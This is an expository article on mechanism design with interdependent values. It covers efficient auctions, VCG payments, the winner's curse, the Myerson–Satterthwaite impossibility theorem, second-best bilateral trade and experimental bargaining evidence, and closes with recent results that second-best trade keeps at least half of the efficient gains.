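# Mechanism design with interdependent values: why efficient trade fails and when it can be achieved

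## What is an efficient mechanism, and what are interdependent values?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to choose the rules of an auction, a market or a collective decision when participants hold private information and will use it to their own advantage. Leonid Hurwicz started the field in 1960. He described a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a known rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages, according to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences survey that accompanied that year's Nobel prize in economics. In 1972 he added the idea of incentive compatibility, which means that it is in participants' own interest to report what they know.

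Participants often do not know what every outcome is worth to them, although the simplest theory assumes they do. A company bidding for drilling rights would like to see its rival's geological survey, and the buyer of a used car would like to know what the seller knows. Values are interdependent when one agent's private information affects what an outcome is worth to another agent. This makes it harder, and sometimes impossible, to get a good to whoever values it most.

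### The model

Suppose an owner holds the drilling rights to a tract of land with oil under it, and two companies want them. Nobody knows how large the reserves are, but each company has run a seismic test and knows its own drilling costs. All sums below are in millions of dollars.

Each agent *i* has a private signal, or type, sᵢ, and s is the list of all agents' signals. A valuation function vᵢ(k, s) gives the value of outcome k to agent *i*, given all the signals. In the standard model, as described in *Online Combinatorial Allocation with Interdependent Values* (2025), the signals are private and the valuation functions are public. Company 2 therefore knows what dollar value company 1 would place on any pair of test results, and lacks only company 1's result. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, call public valuation functions a strong assumption and look for auction rules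 that work even if the auctioneer does not know the functions.

Utility is quasi-linear, meaning that agent *i*'s utility is vᵢ(k, s) + tᵢ, where tᵢ is the payment it receives (negative if it pays). Because a dollar counts the same for everyone, payments among the agents cancel out of the total, and efficiency depends only on the outcome k. A mechanism is efficient if, for every set of signals, it picks the outcome with the highest total value. For the tract, the rights must go to whoever values them most given all the parties' combined information.

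Maskin's *Auctions and Efficiency* shows why resale may not correct a bad allocation. Suppose company 1 has won rights that are worth 100 to it, and believes that company 2's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. Company 1's most profitable asking price is 150. If company 2's value is between 100 and 150, it refuses to buy, and company 1 keeps the rights even though company 2 values them more.

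### What the rules must satisfy

In a direct mechanism, each agent reports its signal, truthfully or not, and the rules turn the reports into an outcome k and payments t. Georgiadis's *Mechanism Design & Optimal Auctions* calls a mechanism incentive compatible if truth-telling by everyone is an equilibrium of the chosen kind. Three kinds of equilibrium matter here.

The mildest is Bayesian incentive compatibility, in which truth is best on average. Write s₋ᵢ for the signals of everyone except *i*. For every true signal sᵢ and every possible false report rᵢ,

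E[vᵢ(k(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ), s) + tᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[vᵢ(k(rᵢ, s₋ᵢ), s) + tᵢ(rᵢ, s₋ᵢ)],

where agent *i* takes the average over the others' signals, using its beliefs about them and assuming that they report truthfully. The true signals s stay inside vᵢ on both sides. A lie changes the decision and the payment, but it does not change how much oil there is.

Ex post incentive compatibility requires the same inequality to hold for every possible s₋ᵢ, not just on average. A company that reported honestly would then not regret it after seeing its rival's test, provided the rival was honest too. Making truth-telling a dominant strategy is a stronger requirement, because honesty must then be best whatever the others report, even if they lie.

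Interim individual rationality requires that each agent, knowing its own signal but not the others', expects to do at least as well by participating as by staying out. For the owner, staying out means keeping the tract. Budget balance requires that the payments sum to zero, so that the scheme needs no outside money. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (2025) achieves budget balance with a single price that the buyer pays and the seller receives.

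Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes a reasonable-looking trading plan that gives the seller an incentive to lie. An object is worth 0 or 80 to its seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer. Each trader's two values are equally likely, and the traders' values are independent. A mediator asks for both values, recommends trade whenever the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between them. A seller whose value is 0 gets 10 or 50 if he reports it honestly, an average of 30. If he claims 80, he sells only half the time, but at a price of 90, so he averages 45 and does better by lying. To prevent this, the mediator can pay him more for honesty or make trade less likely when a seller claims 80. The surplus an agent must receive to report honestly is its information rent, and the alternative to paying it is to give up some trades.

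### The revelation principle

There is no limit to the rules an auction could have, but nobody has to search through them all. By the revelation principle, any equilibrium of any mechanism can be reproduced by an incentive-compatible direct mechanism. Allan Gibbard formulated a first version of the principle in 1973, several economists independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium, and Myerson gave it its most general form.

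Suppose that in an equilibrium of some mechanism, an agent with signal s sends the message m(s). A mediator could instead collect reports of the signals, work out the message each agent would have sent, and apply the old rules to those messages. An agent who falsely reports s′ then gets what m(s′) would have brought under the old rules. But the agent could already have sent m(s′) under those rules, and preferred m(s). Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium with the same outcome as before. In Myerson's words, "nobody can gain by lying to himself". The argument does not require private values. If no direct mechanism is both efficient and incentive compatible, then no other mechanism has an efficient equilibrium either.

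The principle applies to one equilibrium at a time. A mechanism achieves partial implementation if it gives the desired outcome in at least one equilibrium. Full implementation is harder because it requires the desired outcome in every equilibrium, and it has its own conditions.

### Private, common and interdependent values

Different assumptions about the tract produce the three cases. If a public survey has settled the size of the reserves and the companies differ only in drilling costs, values are private, because each company's value depends only on its own signal. If costs are identical and only the reserves are uncertain, the rights have a common value. They are worth the same to both companies, though each has different evidence about that value. *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) points out that efficiency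 among the bidders is then trivial, since it makes no difference which company wins. If costs differ and the reserves are also uncertain, values are interdependent in the general sense, and efficiency again depends on which company wins.

Maskin writes the general case as yᵢ = z + zᵢ, where z is common to all buyers and zᵢ is specific to buyer *i*. Each buyer sees only a noisy signal of its own yᵢ, so a rival's signal is useful because it contains information about z. A bidder's signal can also lower the good's value to its rivals, as in *Winner's bliss* (2026), roughly as evidence of heavy crude would raise an oil field's value to a company equipped to refine it and lower it for one that is not.

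Interdependence is different from correlation between signals. In the earlier example with known reserves and private costs, if both companies hire rigs in the same regional market, their costs move together, and company 1 can guess something about company 2's value from its own. But seeing company 2's accounts would not change what the rights are worth to company 1, so the values are still private even though they are correlated. Values can also be interdependent when signals are independent. This happens if each company has tested a different half of the tract, the two halves are geologically unrelated, and the rights are worth s₁ + s₂ to either company. Each company then needs the other's signal to work out what the rights are worth to it. Goldner (2023), in *Interdependent Values I*, lists this sum as the "wallet game", in which people bid for the combined contents of their wallets.

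Correlation affects what an agent believes about others, while interdependence affects how much the good is worth to that agent. The literature does not always use these terms consistently. *Approximate Revenue Maximization in Interdependent Value Settings* (2014) uses "interdependent" for both correlated and common values, while Dasgupta and Maskin use "common values" for any case where one buyer's information matters to another.

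### Two solutions for private values

With private values, efficiency alone is easy to achieve. In the auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the rights are worth 70 to company 1. Its bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays. Bidding below 70 can only make it lose auctions it would have won at a price below 70, and bidding above 70 can only make it win auctions at a price above 70. Bidding its true value is therefore a dominant strategy for each company, so the company with the higher value wins.

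Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to other collective decisions. In the resulting Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, the rules choose the outcome k* with the highest total reported value and pay agent *i*

tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(k*, rⱼ) + hᵢ(r₋ᵢ),

which is the others' reported value from the chosen outcome plus a term that *i*'s own report cannot affect. Add *i*'s own value, and its payoff is the total value of the outcome plus something beyond its control. The rules already maximise the total of the reports, so agent *i* does best by reporting truthfully. The usual choice of hᵢ makes each agent pay for the harm that its presence does to the others. If company 2 values the rights at 50, company 1 deprives it of 50 by winning, and pays 50.

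The scheme's payments may not balance. Suppose the owner is also an agent, with a value of 40, and faces a single company with a value of 70. The company pays 40, the value the owner gives up by selling. The owner receives 70, the value the company gains from the sale. Someone outside has to supply the missing 30, which here is the entire gain from trade. In other settings the scheme collects too much, which is no better because, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, returning the surplus to the participants destroys their reason to be truthful, and wasting it is inefficient.

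In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to balance the budget by requiring only Bayesian incentive compatibility. Their mechanism pays each agent the *expected* value of the outcome to the others, given that agent's own report. The other agents fund this payment, so all payments sum to zero. An agent's report doesn't affect what it contributes to the others' payments, so reporting truthfully is still best on average.

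However, some types lose by taking part. Suppose the owner's value c and the company's value v are independent and each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. The company's report v costs the owner v²/200 on average, and the company pays that amount. It also pays the owner's reward, (10,000 − c²)/200, which averages 33.3. Since the company gets the tract with probability v/100, its expected gain is v²/100 − v²/200 − 33.3, or v²/200 − 33.3. A company with a value of 0 never gets the tract but still pays 33.3 on average. Any company with a value below about 82 would rather not take part.

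A fixed side payment from the owner cannot fix this. The worst-off type of owner, the one with c = 100, gains only 16.7 from taking part, while the worst-off type of company loses twice that amount. The mechanism works if participation is compulsory, but the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem shows that no other mechanism solves the problem when participation is voluntary.

### The winner's curse

When values are interdependent, the winner tends to have overestimated what it is buying, a problem that does not arise with private values. Suppose the rights are worth 100 to either company, and each company's test independently gives an estimate of 90 or 110 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the company with the higher estimate tends to win. With two companies, at least one estimate is 110 three times out of four, so the winning estimate averages 105. With five companies, it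 averages 109.4. If every company bids 3 less than its estimate and the winner pays its bid, the winner loses 2 on average against one rival and 6.4 against four.

A bidder makes a mistake if it treats its own estimate as the value of the rights it will get, because winning means that its rivals' tests came out no higher than its own. A careful bidder therefore works out what the rights are worth given both its own signal and the assumption that it wins, and bids less accordingly. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, and stresses that the curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational.

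People do fall for the winner's curse. In an experiment that Thaler describes, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars worth $8 to business students in 48 auctions. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The evidence from oil leases is more mixed. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau calculated that 12 of 18 frequent bidders in the Gulf of Mexico would have earned more by scaling all their bids down, but a later study by Porter and his co-authors of US offshore leases from 1954 to 1970 found that bidders were aware of the curse and bid largely as equilibrium theory predicts. The theorems of mechanism design assume bidders who account for the curse in this way. These bidders make no systematic losses, but their willingness to pay still depends on what they can infer from winning about other people's signals.

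### Why truth stops being a dominant strategy

A company that does not know its own value cannot simply bid it, and the Vickrey auction loses its efficiency along with its dominant strategy. Dasgupta and Maskin show this with three buyers whose values are

v₁ = s₁ + ½s₂ + ¼s₃, v₂ = s₂ + ¼s₁ + ½s₃, v₃ = s₃.

Let s₁ = s₂ = 1. Buyer 1 has the highest value if s₃ is just below 1, and buyer 2 does if it is just above 1. Only buyer 3 knows s₃, and the bids of buyers 1 and 2 can depend only on their own signals, so the auction cannot select the right winner in both cases.

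The obvious repair is to collect signals instead of bids and compute the values from them. In the example with two companies, where v₁ = s₁ + ½s₂ and v₂ = s₂ + ½s₁, the company with the higher signal has the higher value. That company wins and pays what the rights would have been worth to it at the lowest signal with which it could still have won, which is the price Goldner gives for such auctions. A winning company 1 therefore pays 1½ times company 2's report. If company 2 reports honestly, company 1's profit from winning is s₁ + ½s₂ − 1½s₂ = s₁ − s₂, which is positive exactly when company 1 has the higher value. The same holds for company 2, so each company does best by reporting truthfully when the other does, whatever the other's signal is. This makes the mechanism ex post incentive compatible.

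Now let s₁ = 60 and s₂ = 20, and suppose that company 2 reports 50. If company 1 reports honestly, it wins and pays 75 for rights worth 70. It would do better to report 40 and lose. Company 2's lie costs it nothing when company 1 is honest, since it loses the auction whether it reports 20 or 50.

With private values, a rival's lie can change the winner or the price but not what the prize is worth to an honest bidder, so that bidder never pays more than its own value. Here the false report also distorts the mechanism's estimate of company 1's own value, and company 1 cannot correct it. *Fair Division with Interdependent Values* (2023) traces the impossibility of dominant-strategy truthfulness in single-item auctions to this dependence. *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1998) cites a 1988 result by Steven Williams and Roy Radner that, with interdependent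 values, efficient mechanisms in which truth is a dominant strategy do not in general exist. Most later work therefore asks for truthfulness in the ex post or Bayesian sense.

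## Why can a buyer and a seller with private values not always trade efficiently?

Under d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism, the worst-off types of owner and company together needed 16.7 more for both to be willing to take part. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) found a formula for this shortfall that depends only on the probabilities of the different values. So every efficient mechanism with honest reporting and a balanced budget is 16.7 short in that example, and most other trading problems have a shortfall too.

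### The theorem

A seller owns one indivisible object that a buyer might want. The seller's value c lies between a₁ and b₁, and the buyer's value v lies between a₂ and b₂. These values are private and statistically independent. Both traders know the distributions, F₁ for the seller's value and F₂ for the buyer's, and each distribution has a continuous, positive density over its whole interval. Both traders are risk neutral and have quasi-linear utility. The two intervals overlap, so either trader might value the object more.

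Under these assumptions, no mechanism can be efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible, interim individually rational and budget balanced at the same time. By the revelation principle, the result covers every equilibrium of every bargaining procedure, including haggling, sealed offers and mediation, as long as both sides can walk away and no outsider adds money.

### Why the rents exceed the gains

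The proof compares the rent that each trader needs in order to report honestly with the surplus that trade creates.

Let p₁(c) be the probability that a seller with value c sells, and U₁(c) its expected gain over keeping the object. This seller can always claim that its value is c′. It then sells with probability p₁(c′), on the terms meant for c′, but gives up something worth c to it instead of c′. Honesty therefore requires

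U₁(c) ≥ U₁(c′) + (c′ − c)p₁(c′).

The same condition must hold with c and c′ swapped, and together the two conditions put bounds on the difference in gains:

(c′ − c)p₁(c) ≥ U₁(c) − U₁(c′) ≥ (c′ − c)p₁(c′).

As c′ approaches c, the bounds meet, and the slope of U₁ is −p₁(c). In other words, if a seller's value is a dollar lower, its expected gain must be higher by a dollar times its chance of selling. Adding up these slopes gives

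U₁(c) = U₁(b₁) + ∫ p₁(t) dt, with t running from c to b₁.

Payments don't appear in this formula, so the seller's gain depends only on p₁, which the trading rule determines, and on U₁(b₁), the gain of the worst-off type. The integral is the information rent. The same steps give the buyer's gain, U₂(v) = U₂(a₂) + ∫ p₂(t) dt, where t runs from a₂, the buyer's worst-off type, to v.

If trade is efficient, a seller with value t sells whenever the buyer's value is above t, so p₁(t) = 1 − F₂(t). A buyer with value t buys whenever the seller's value is below t, so p₂(t) = F₁(t). The seller's slice of rent at t goes to every seller with a value below t, a fraction F₁(t) of sellers, so the seller's average rent is the integral of F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)) from a₁ to b₁. The buyer's slice at t goes to every buyer with a value above t, a fraction 1 − F₂(t) of buyers, so the buyer's average rent is the integral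 of the same expression from a₂ to b₂.

The gains from trade turn out to be an integral of that expression too. When v exceeds c, the gain v − c is the length of the stretch between them, and any point t falls inside that stretch with probability F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)). Expected gains are the integral from a₁ to b₂. If both values range over the same interval, each trader's average rent equals the entire expected gain, so together they need twice what trade creates. In general, the rents exceed the gains by

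D = ∫ (1 − F₂(t))F₁(t) dt, with t running from a₂ to b₁,

which is positive whenever the intervals overlap. Under a balanced budget the traders have only the gains to divide, so U₁(b₁) + U₂(a₂) = −D, and at least one worst-off type loses by taking part. D is also the smallest expected subsidy with which an outsider could make efficient trade possible.

### The same result from a budget deficit

The VCG mechanism, which needed outside money when the owner sold to a single company, gives a shorter proof of the theorem. Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, proved that no other efficient mechanism in which every type takes part willingly can have a smaller expected deficit.

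They start from payoff equivalence. If two incentive-compatible mechanisms choose the same outcomes, an agent's expected payoffs in the two differ only by a constant that is the same for all its types. This is because the slopes above depend on who trades, not on who pays. Williams (1999), in *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms*, proved a closely related result: any efficient Bayesian mechanism gives agents who know their own signals the same expected payoffs as some VCG-type mechanism. A designer who wants efficiency can therefore choose only the constants. To collect as much money as possible, the designer raises each agent's fixed charge until the worst-off type just breaks even. If even this version of the VCG mechanism loses money on average, so does every efficient mechanism with voluntary participation.

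With both values between 0 and 1, a seller with value 1 and a buyer with value 0 already break even under the usual VCG payments. Whenever trade takes place, the buyer pays the seller's value c and the seller receives the buyer's value v, leaving a deficit of v − c. The expected deficit therefore equals the whole expected gain from trade, and the theorem follows.

Conversely, if the VCG mechanism with these charges at least breaks even on average, some efficient mechanism balances its budget in every case. Krishna and Perry construct one by taking d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism and adding fixed side payments that sum to zero.

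The same reasoning applies beyond one buyer and one seller. Williams used his equivalence to extend the impossibility to trade among many parties, and Krishna and Perry applied theirs to public projects. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and two residents value it at 70 and 60. It is worth building, but neither resident's value covers the cost alone. Under VCG, each resident pays the part of the cost that the other's value doesn't cover, so the first pays 40 and the second pays 30, which together fall short of the cost. By contrast, when a company divides resources that nobody yet owns among its divisions, no division can lose by taking part, VCG never runs a deficit, and a balanced efficient mechanism exists. The seller's right to keep the object is therefore part of the difficulty, which is why dividing ownership in advance can help.

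The budget test also works whenever agents' signals are independent, even if each signal consists of several numbers. With interdependent values, the VCG payments no longer work, but if another efficient, incentive-compatible mechanism exists, the test can use that mechanism's expected budget instead. When signals are correlated, the link between outcomes and payoffs no longer holds, because an agent's beliefs about the others change with its own signal.

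### How much trade survives in the uniform case

In the earlier example of the owner and the company, both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, in units of $100 million. Then F₁(t) = F₂(t) = t, and first-best gains are the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, or 1/6. The subsidy D is the same integral, so an outsider would have to put in an amount equal to the full gains from trade.

Without that money, the traders have to give up some deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, for any trading rule, the combined gain of the two worst-off types is the average of

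[v − (1 − F₂(v))/f₂(v)] − [c + F₁(c)/f₁(c)],

counted only when trade takes place, where f₁ and f₂ are the densities. The fractions are the cost of honesty. If the rules let a buyer with value v trade more often, every buyer with a higher value needs a larger rent, and the same goes for sellers with lower values. A trading rule is feasible if this average is not negative, and if sellers sell no more often, and buyers buy no less often, as their values rise.

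In the uniform case, the expression is 2(v − c − ½), so the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least ½ on average across the deals that take place. If they trade whenever v is above c, the average difference is only 1/3. Dropping the deals with the smallest differences raises the average with the smallest loss of gains from trade. If they trade only when the difference is at least g, the average is g + (1 − g)/3, which reaches ½ at g = ¼.

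The second-best rule is therefore to trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼. The probability of trade falls from 1/2 to 9/32, and expected gains are 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, which is 27/32 of the first best, or about 84%. The traders lose 7/16 of the efficient deals but less than 1/6 of the gains, because the lost deals are the least valuable. The share of gains achieved is much lower for some other distributions.

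For a wide class of distributions, the second-best rule multiplies both fractions in the bracketed expression by a number α between 0 and 1, and allows trade when the result is positive. α is just large enough to balance the budget, which makes it 1/3 in the uniform case. A profit-maximizing broker who controls all trade between the two would set α to 1. In the uniform case, trade would then occur only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ½. By the same calculation as before, the total gains would fall to 1/12, half of the first best.

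### Splitting the difference

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple game that requires no calculation by a designer. The seller names an asking price and the buyer names a bid at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise the seller keeps the object.

Neither side names its true value. In the uniform case, one equilibrium has the seller ask ⅔c + ¼ and the buyer bid ⅔v + 1/12. The seller's asks are then spread evenly between ¼ and 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid b slightly, it wins some extra deals, each worth v − b, but pays half of the increase on every deal it would have made anyway. The number of those deals is proportional to b − ¼, so the two effects cancel when v − b = ½(b − ¼), which gives b = ⅔v + 1/12. A symmetric calculation gives the seller's ask.

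The bid reaches the ask exactly when v − c is at least ¼, so this equilibrium achieves the second best, meaning that no bargaining procedure with voluntary participation and no subsidy has an equilibrium with higher expected gains. An owner who values the tract at 40 asks for 51.7, and a company that values it at 60 bids 48.3, so they don't trade, even though a sale would create a gain of 20. If the company values the tract at 70, it bids 55 and they trade at 53.3.

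The game has many other equilibria, and some are far worse. If the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always bids 0, neither can gain by changing only their own price, and they never trade. The game therefore only partially implements the second best, meaning that some but not all of its equilibria achieve it.

### Which assumptions matter

The impossibility result requires that each trader's range of possible values have no gaps. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each with probability ½. A fixed price of 2, with trade only if both accept, is efficient, because trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3. If a tiny amount of probability is spread over the values in between, the impossibility returns, and the formula for D gives a required subsidy of about ½, as large as the expected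 gains from trade. But the fixed price of 2 still captures almost all of those gains, because the values in between hardly ever occur. D, the subsidy needed for perfect efficiency, can therefore be large even when the gains lost without it are negligible.

Gaps between possible values do not always make efficient trade possible. In Myerson's example from the previous section, the seller's value was 0 or 80 and the buyer's was 20 or 100. A seller with value 0 could claim 80 and sell half the time for at least 80, so it needs an expected rent of at least 40 to report truthfully. A buyer with value 100 needs at least 40 for the same reason. Each of these types appears half the time, so their combined rents average at least 40, while the gains from efficient trade average only 35.

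If the ranges of possible values do not overlap, the problem does not arise. Suppose the seller's value is between 0 and 1 and the buyer's is between 2 and 3. Trade is then always efficient, and any price between 1 and 2 is acceptable to both, so neither has to reveal their value.

The owner and the company can trade efficiently if they sign a binding contract before either knows its own value. They can agree to use d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism, which in the example gives the owner 33.3 on average and costs the company 16.7 on average. If the owner also pays the company 25 up front, each expects to gain 8.3, so both would sign. However, a party may regret the contract once it learns its value, so the contract works only if neither can then withdraw.

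The assumption of quasi-linear utility matters a great deal. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, consider traders whose utility is (1 + θ)m if they have the object and m if they do not, where m is their money and θ, between 0 and 1, is their private type. Owning the object makes money more enjoyable, as owning a house might make buying furniture more enjoyable. Because utilities no longer add up in dollars, "efficient" here has to mean Pareto efficient, which means that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

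Suppose the seller has 40 in money and the buyer has 60. Garratt and Pycia's mechanism is a lottery in which one trader gets the object and all 100 of the money. The seller wins with probability 0.4 and the buyer with probability 0.6. A seller of type c has expected utility 0.4 × (1 + c) × 100 = 40(1 + c), the same as without trade. A buyer of type v has expected utility 60(1 + v), which is more than the 60 it gets without trade. The traders don't report their types, so they have no opportunity to lie. The lottery is also Pareto efficient, since money is worth most to whoever has the object.

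Few people would stake all their money on such a lottery, but the general result covers less extreme cases. It applies to goods that people will pay more for as they get richer, and to types that affect the usefulness of the good more than that of money. If utilities do not depend too strongly on private information, efficient trade is possible for every initial division of money except possibly one. In an earlier version, Garratt and Pycia (2014) divide the proof into three cases according to how much money the seller starts with. If the seller has a lot, leaving the object with the seller is efficient. If the seller has little, a sale on fixed terms is efficient. The rules need the traders' reports only in the intermediate case, where the reports adjust the odds of a lottery. Efficient trade remains possible for preferences arbitrarily close to quasi-linear ones, but the closer they are,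 the less utilities can depend on private information. For a company trading an asset that is small relative to its wealth, the original theorem is probably the better guide.

### Sealed-bid bargaining in the laboratory

Experimenters have mostly tested the split-the-difference game. Radner and Schotter (1989) ran eight experiments with it in *The sealed-bid mechanism*. Subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their bids broadly followed the linear equilibrium, even though the game has many other equilibria. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two experiments of 50 rounds each, in which individual bids and asks also agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution.

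That agreement may not mean that people reason their way to equilibrium, because a mixture of simpler players gives the same averages, as Possajennikov and Saran (2018) point out in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*. A buyer who thinks the seller's ask is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 should bid ⅔v. A buyer who expects the seller to reason in that simple way should bid ⅔v + 1/9. If a quarter of buyers bid the first way and the rest bid the second way, the average bid is ⅔v + 1/12, which is the equilibrium bid.

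To tell these explanations apart, Possajennikov and Saran used seller costs of 10 or 70 and buyer values of 30 or 90, all equally likely. The necessary rents and the gains from trade both average 30, so full efficiency is just possible. In the efficient equilibrium, the low-cost seller and the low-value buyer both name 30, and the other two types both name 70. The subjects did not reach this equilibrium. The low-value buyer earns nothing by bidding 30, so has little reason not to try a lower bid. A model in which players start with simple reasoning and adjust to experience reproduced most of what happened over time.

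When Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, let pairs of buyers and sellers communicate before submitting offers, efficiency rose above the highest level that any equilibrium allows, especially when the pairs talked face to face. Many pairs agreed on a single price that reflected both values, and both submitted it. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining*, compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication to study how pairs come to disclose their values to each other.

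These results are consistent with the theorem, which already allows for any amount of talk. They show that some people are more honest than is profitable for them. Saran's *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* can explain the extra efficiency by assuming that a small proportion of traders always tell the truth. Trust seems to matter as well. In *Trust and truth*, by Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, pairs played a prisoners' dilemma before bargaining, and communication substantially raised efficiency among those who had cooperated. But Possajennikov and Saran's subjects did not reach full efficiency even when they could talk, because some misstated their values and a number of worthwhile deals fell through.

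People can also misstate their values even when they cannot gain by it. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, had 40 students bargain for 50 rounds, with sellers' values between 0 and 100 and buyers' between 0 and 200. The experimenters added a bonus to every deal, so the buyer in effect paid the seller's ask and the seller received the buyer's bid. These are the VCG payments, with the experimenters covering the deficit, and they make honesty a dominant strategy. Although the instructions said that a student's own offer would affect their earnings only by deciding whether a deal took place, buyers and sellers continued to shade their offers.

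## What share of the gains from trade must be lost when values are private?

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out full efficiency but doesn't measure how much the traders lose. In the uniform case, the second best keeps 27/32, or about 84%, of the first-best gains. The loss is smaller in Myerson's example, where the seller's value is 0 or 80 and the buyer's is 20 or 100. There the traders can trade every time the gain is 100 and five times out of six when it is 20. Their average gain is 33.3 out of a possible 35, or about 95%.

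The worst-case ratio is the largest share of first-best gains that second-best gains never fall below, whatever the pair of independent distributions. Until 2026, researchers knew only that it was between 0.317 and 0.736. The upper bound, 2/e, came from distributions that Blumrosen and Mizrahi found in 2016. In 2022, Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang proved the first positive lower bound, 1/8.23, or about 12%. They analysed a simple rule in which a coin toss decides which trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Fei's sharper analysis of the same rule raised the lower bound to 1/3.15, or about 0.317.

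In June 2026, Liu, Qin and colleagues proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the second-best mechanism always achieves at least half of the first-best gains, and that no higher share holds for all distributions.

### Why at least half survives

The second-best rule takes a different form for each pair of distributions, so its gains are hard to calculate in general. Liu and colleagues instead bound them using a score that combines gains and budget surplus. Let G be a trading rule's expected gains and B its expected budget surplus, meaning the money left over once every type has received the rent it needs. For any weight λ ≥ 0, the rule's score is G + λB. A feasible rule must have B ≥ 0, so it scores at least G, and the highest score at any λ is therefore at least as high as the second-best gains. By linear programming duality, the two are equal at the right λ. To show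 that the second-best rule achieves at least half of the first-best gains, it is therefore enough to find, for every λ, a rule that scores at least that much, even if that rule runs a deficit.

The next step is to fix the seller's distribution, take all values to be whole numbers, and look for a rule that reaches the target whatever the buyer's distribution is. That distribution could put all its weight on a single value b, so the rule has to pass a separate test at each b. A greedy procedure builds the rule from the lowest buyer value upwards. At each b, it starts with the trade probabilities it used for b − 1. If the test fails, it raises the probability of trade with the lowest-value seller type until the rule passes or the probability reaches 1. If the rule still fails, it moves on to the seller type with the next-lowest value.

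Suppose λ = 1 and the seller's value is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A buyer with value 1 can gain only from a seller with value 0. That trade counts twice, once as a gain and once as budget surplus, so trading a quarter of the time reaches the target of one half. The probability of trade with this seller has to rise to 9/16 for a buyer with value 2 and to 31/32 for a buyer with value 3. A buyer with value 4 always trades with a seller whose value is 0, and trades with a seller whose value is 1 11/32 of the time. The probabilities rise partly because every trade at a low buyer value creates a rent for all buyers with higher values, which trades at those higher values have to cover.

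The hard part is showing that the procedure never gets stuck with no seller type left whose trades would help. Liu and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If the procedure could get stuck, there would be a shortest list of seller types for which it does, but they show that deleting one type would give an even shorter list with the same problem. The figure of one half comes from an extreme case in which the required trade probability is the target share times a number that can approach 2 but never reach it, so a target of one half keeps the probability below 1.

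### Distributions that lose almost half

Liu and colleagues use a family of distributions on values between 0 and 1 to show that one half is the best possible guarantee. In slightly simplified notation, the family has two parameters, a number α between 0 and 1 and a small number ε. The buyer's value is at least t with probability (ε/(ε + t))^α, and the seller's value is at most t with probability (ε/(ε + 1 − t))^α. The buyer's value is then exactly 1 with a small probability P, and the seller's is exactly 0 with the same probability. Most buyers have values near 0 and most sellers have values near 1, so worthwhile deals are rare.

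Only a deal between a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value 1 adds to the budget. Every other deal requires more in rents than it brings in. Under the second-best rule, the surplus funds other deals that involve one of these two extreme types, until it is used up. Sellers with values above 0 never trade with buyers with values below 1.

As ε shrinks, second-best gains come close to P²/(1 − α), while first-best gains come close to P² times the integral of [t(1 − t)]^(−α) from 0 to 1. The share that survives is therefore

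1 / ((1 − α) ∫ [t(1 − t)]^(−α) dt).

This share is about 64% for α = 0.5 and 51% for α = 0.9. It approaches one half as α approaches 1, because nearly all of the integral then comes from the two ends of the interval, and each end contributes about 1/(1 − α). The denominator is the same number that approaches 2 in the greedy argument.

The order of the two limits matters. If α is set to 1 before ε shrinks, the share of the gains that is kept approaches 1 instead of one half. Two pairs of distributions with very similar formulas can therefore lead to very different losses.

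### Many goods and many traders

*Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) extended the guarantee to markets with many goods and traders. One example is a short-term rental platform, where a guest may value every property differently. The model has a list of possible trades, each between one buyer and one seller. A buyer's signal contains its value for each of its possible trades, and a seller's signal contains its costs. The numbers within one agent's signal may be correlated in any way, but different agents' signals are independent. Values and costs add up across trades. The market may limit which trades can take place together, as long as dropping a trade from a permitted set always leaves a permitted set.

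The guarantee covers these multi-dimensional signals because, when values are private, the VCG mechanism makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy however many numbers a signal contains. The only remaining obstacle is funding the rents. With interdependent values, multi-dimensional signals create a separate obstacle, which this result does not address.

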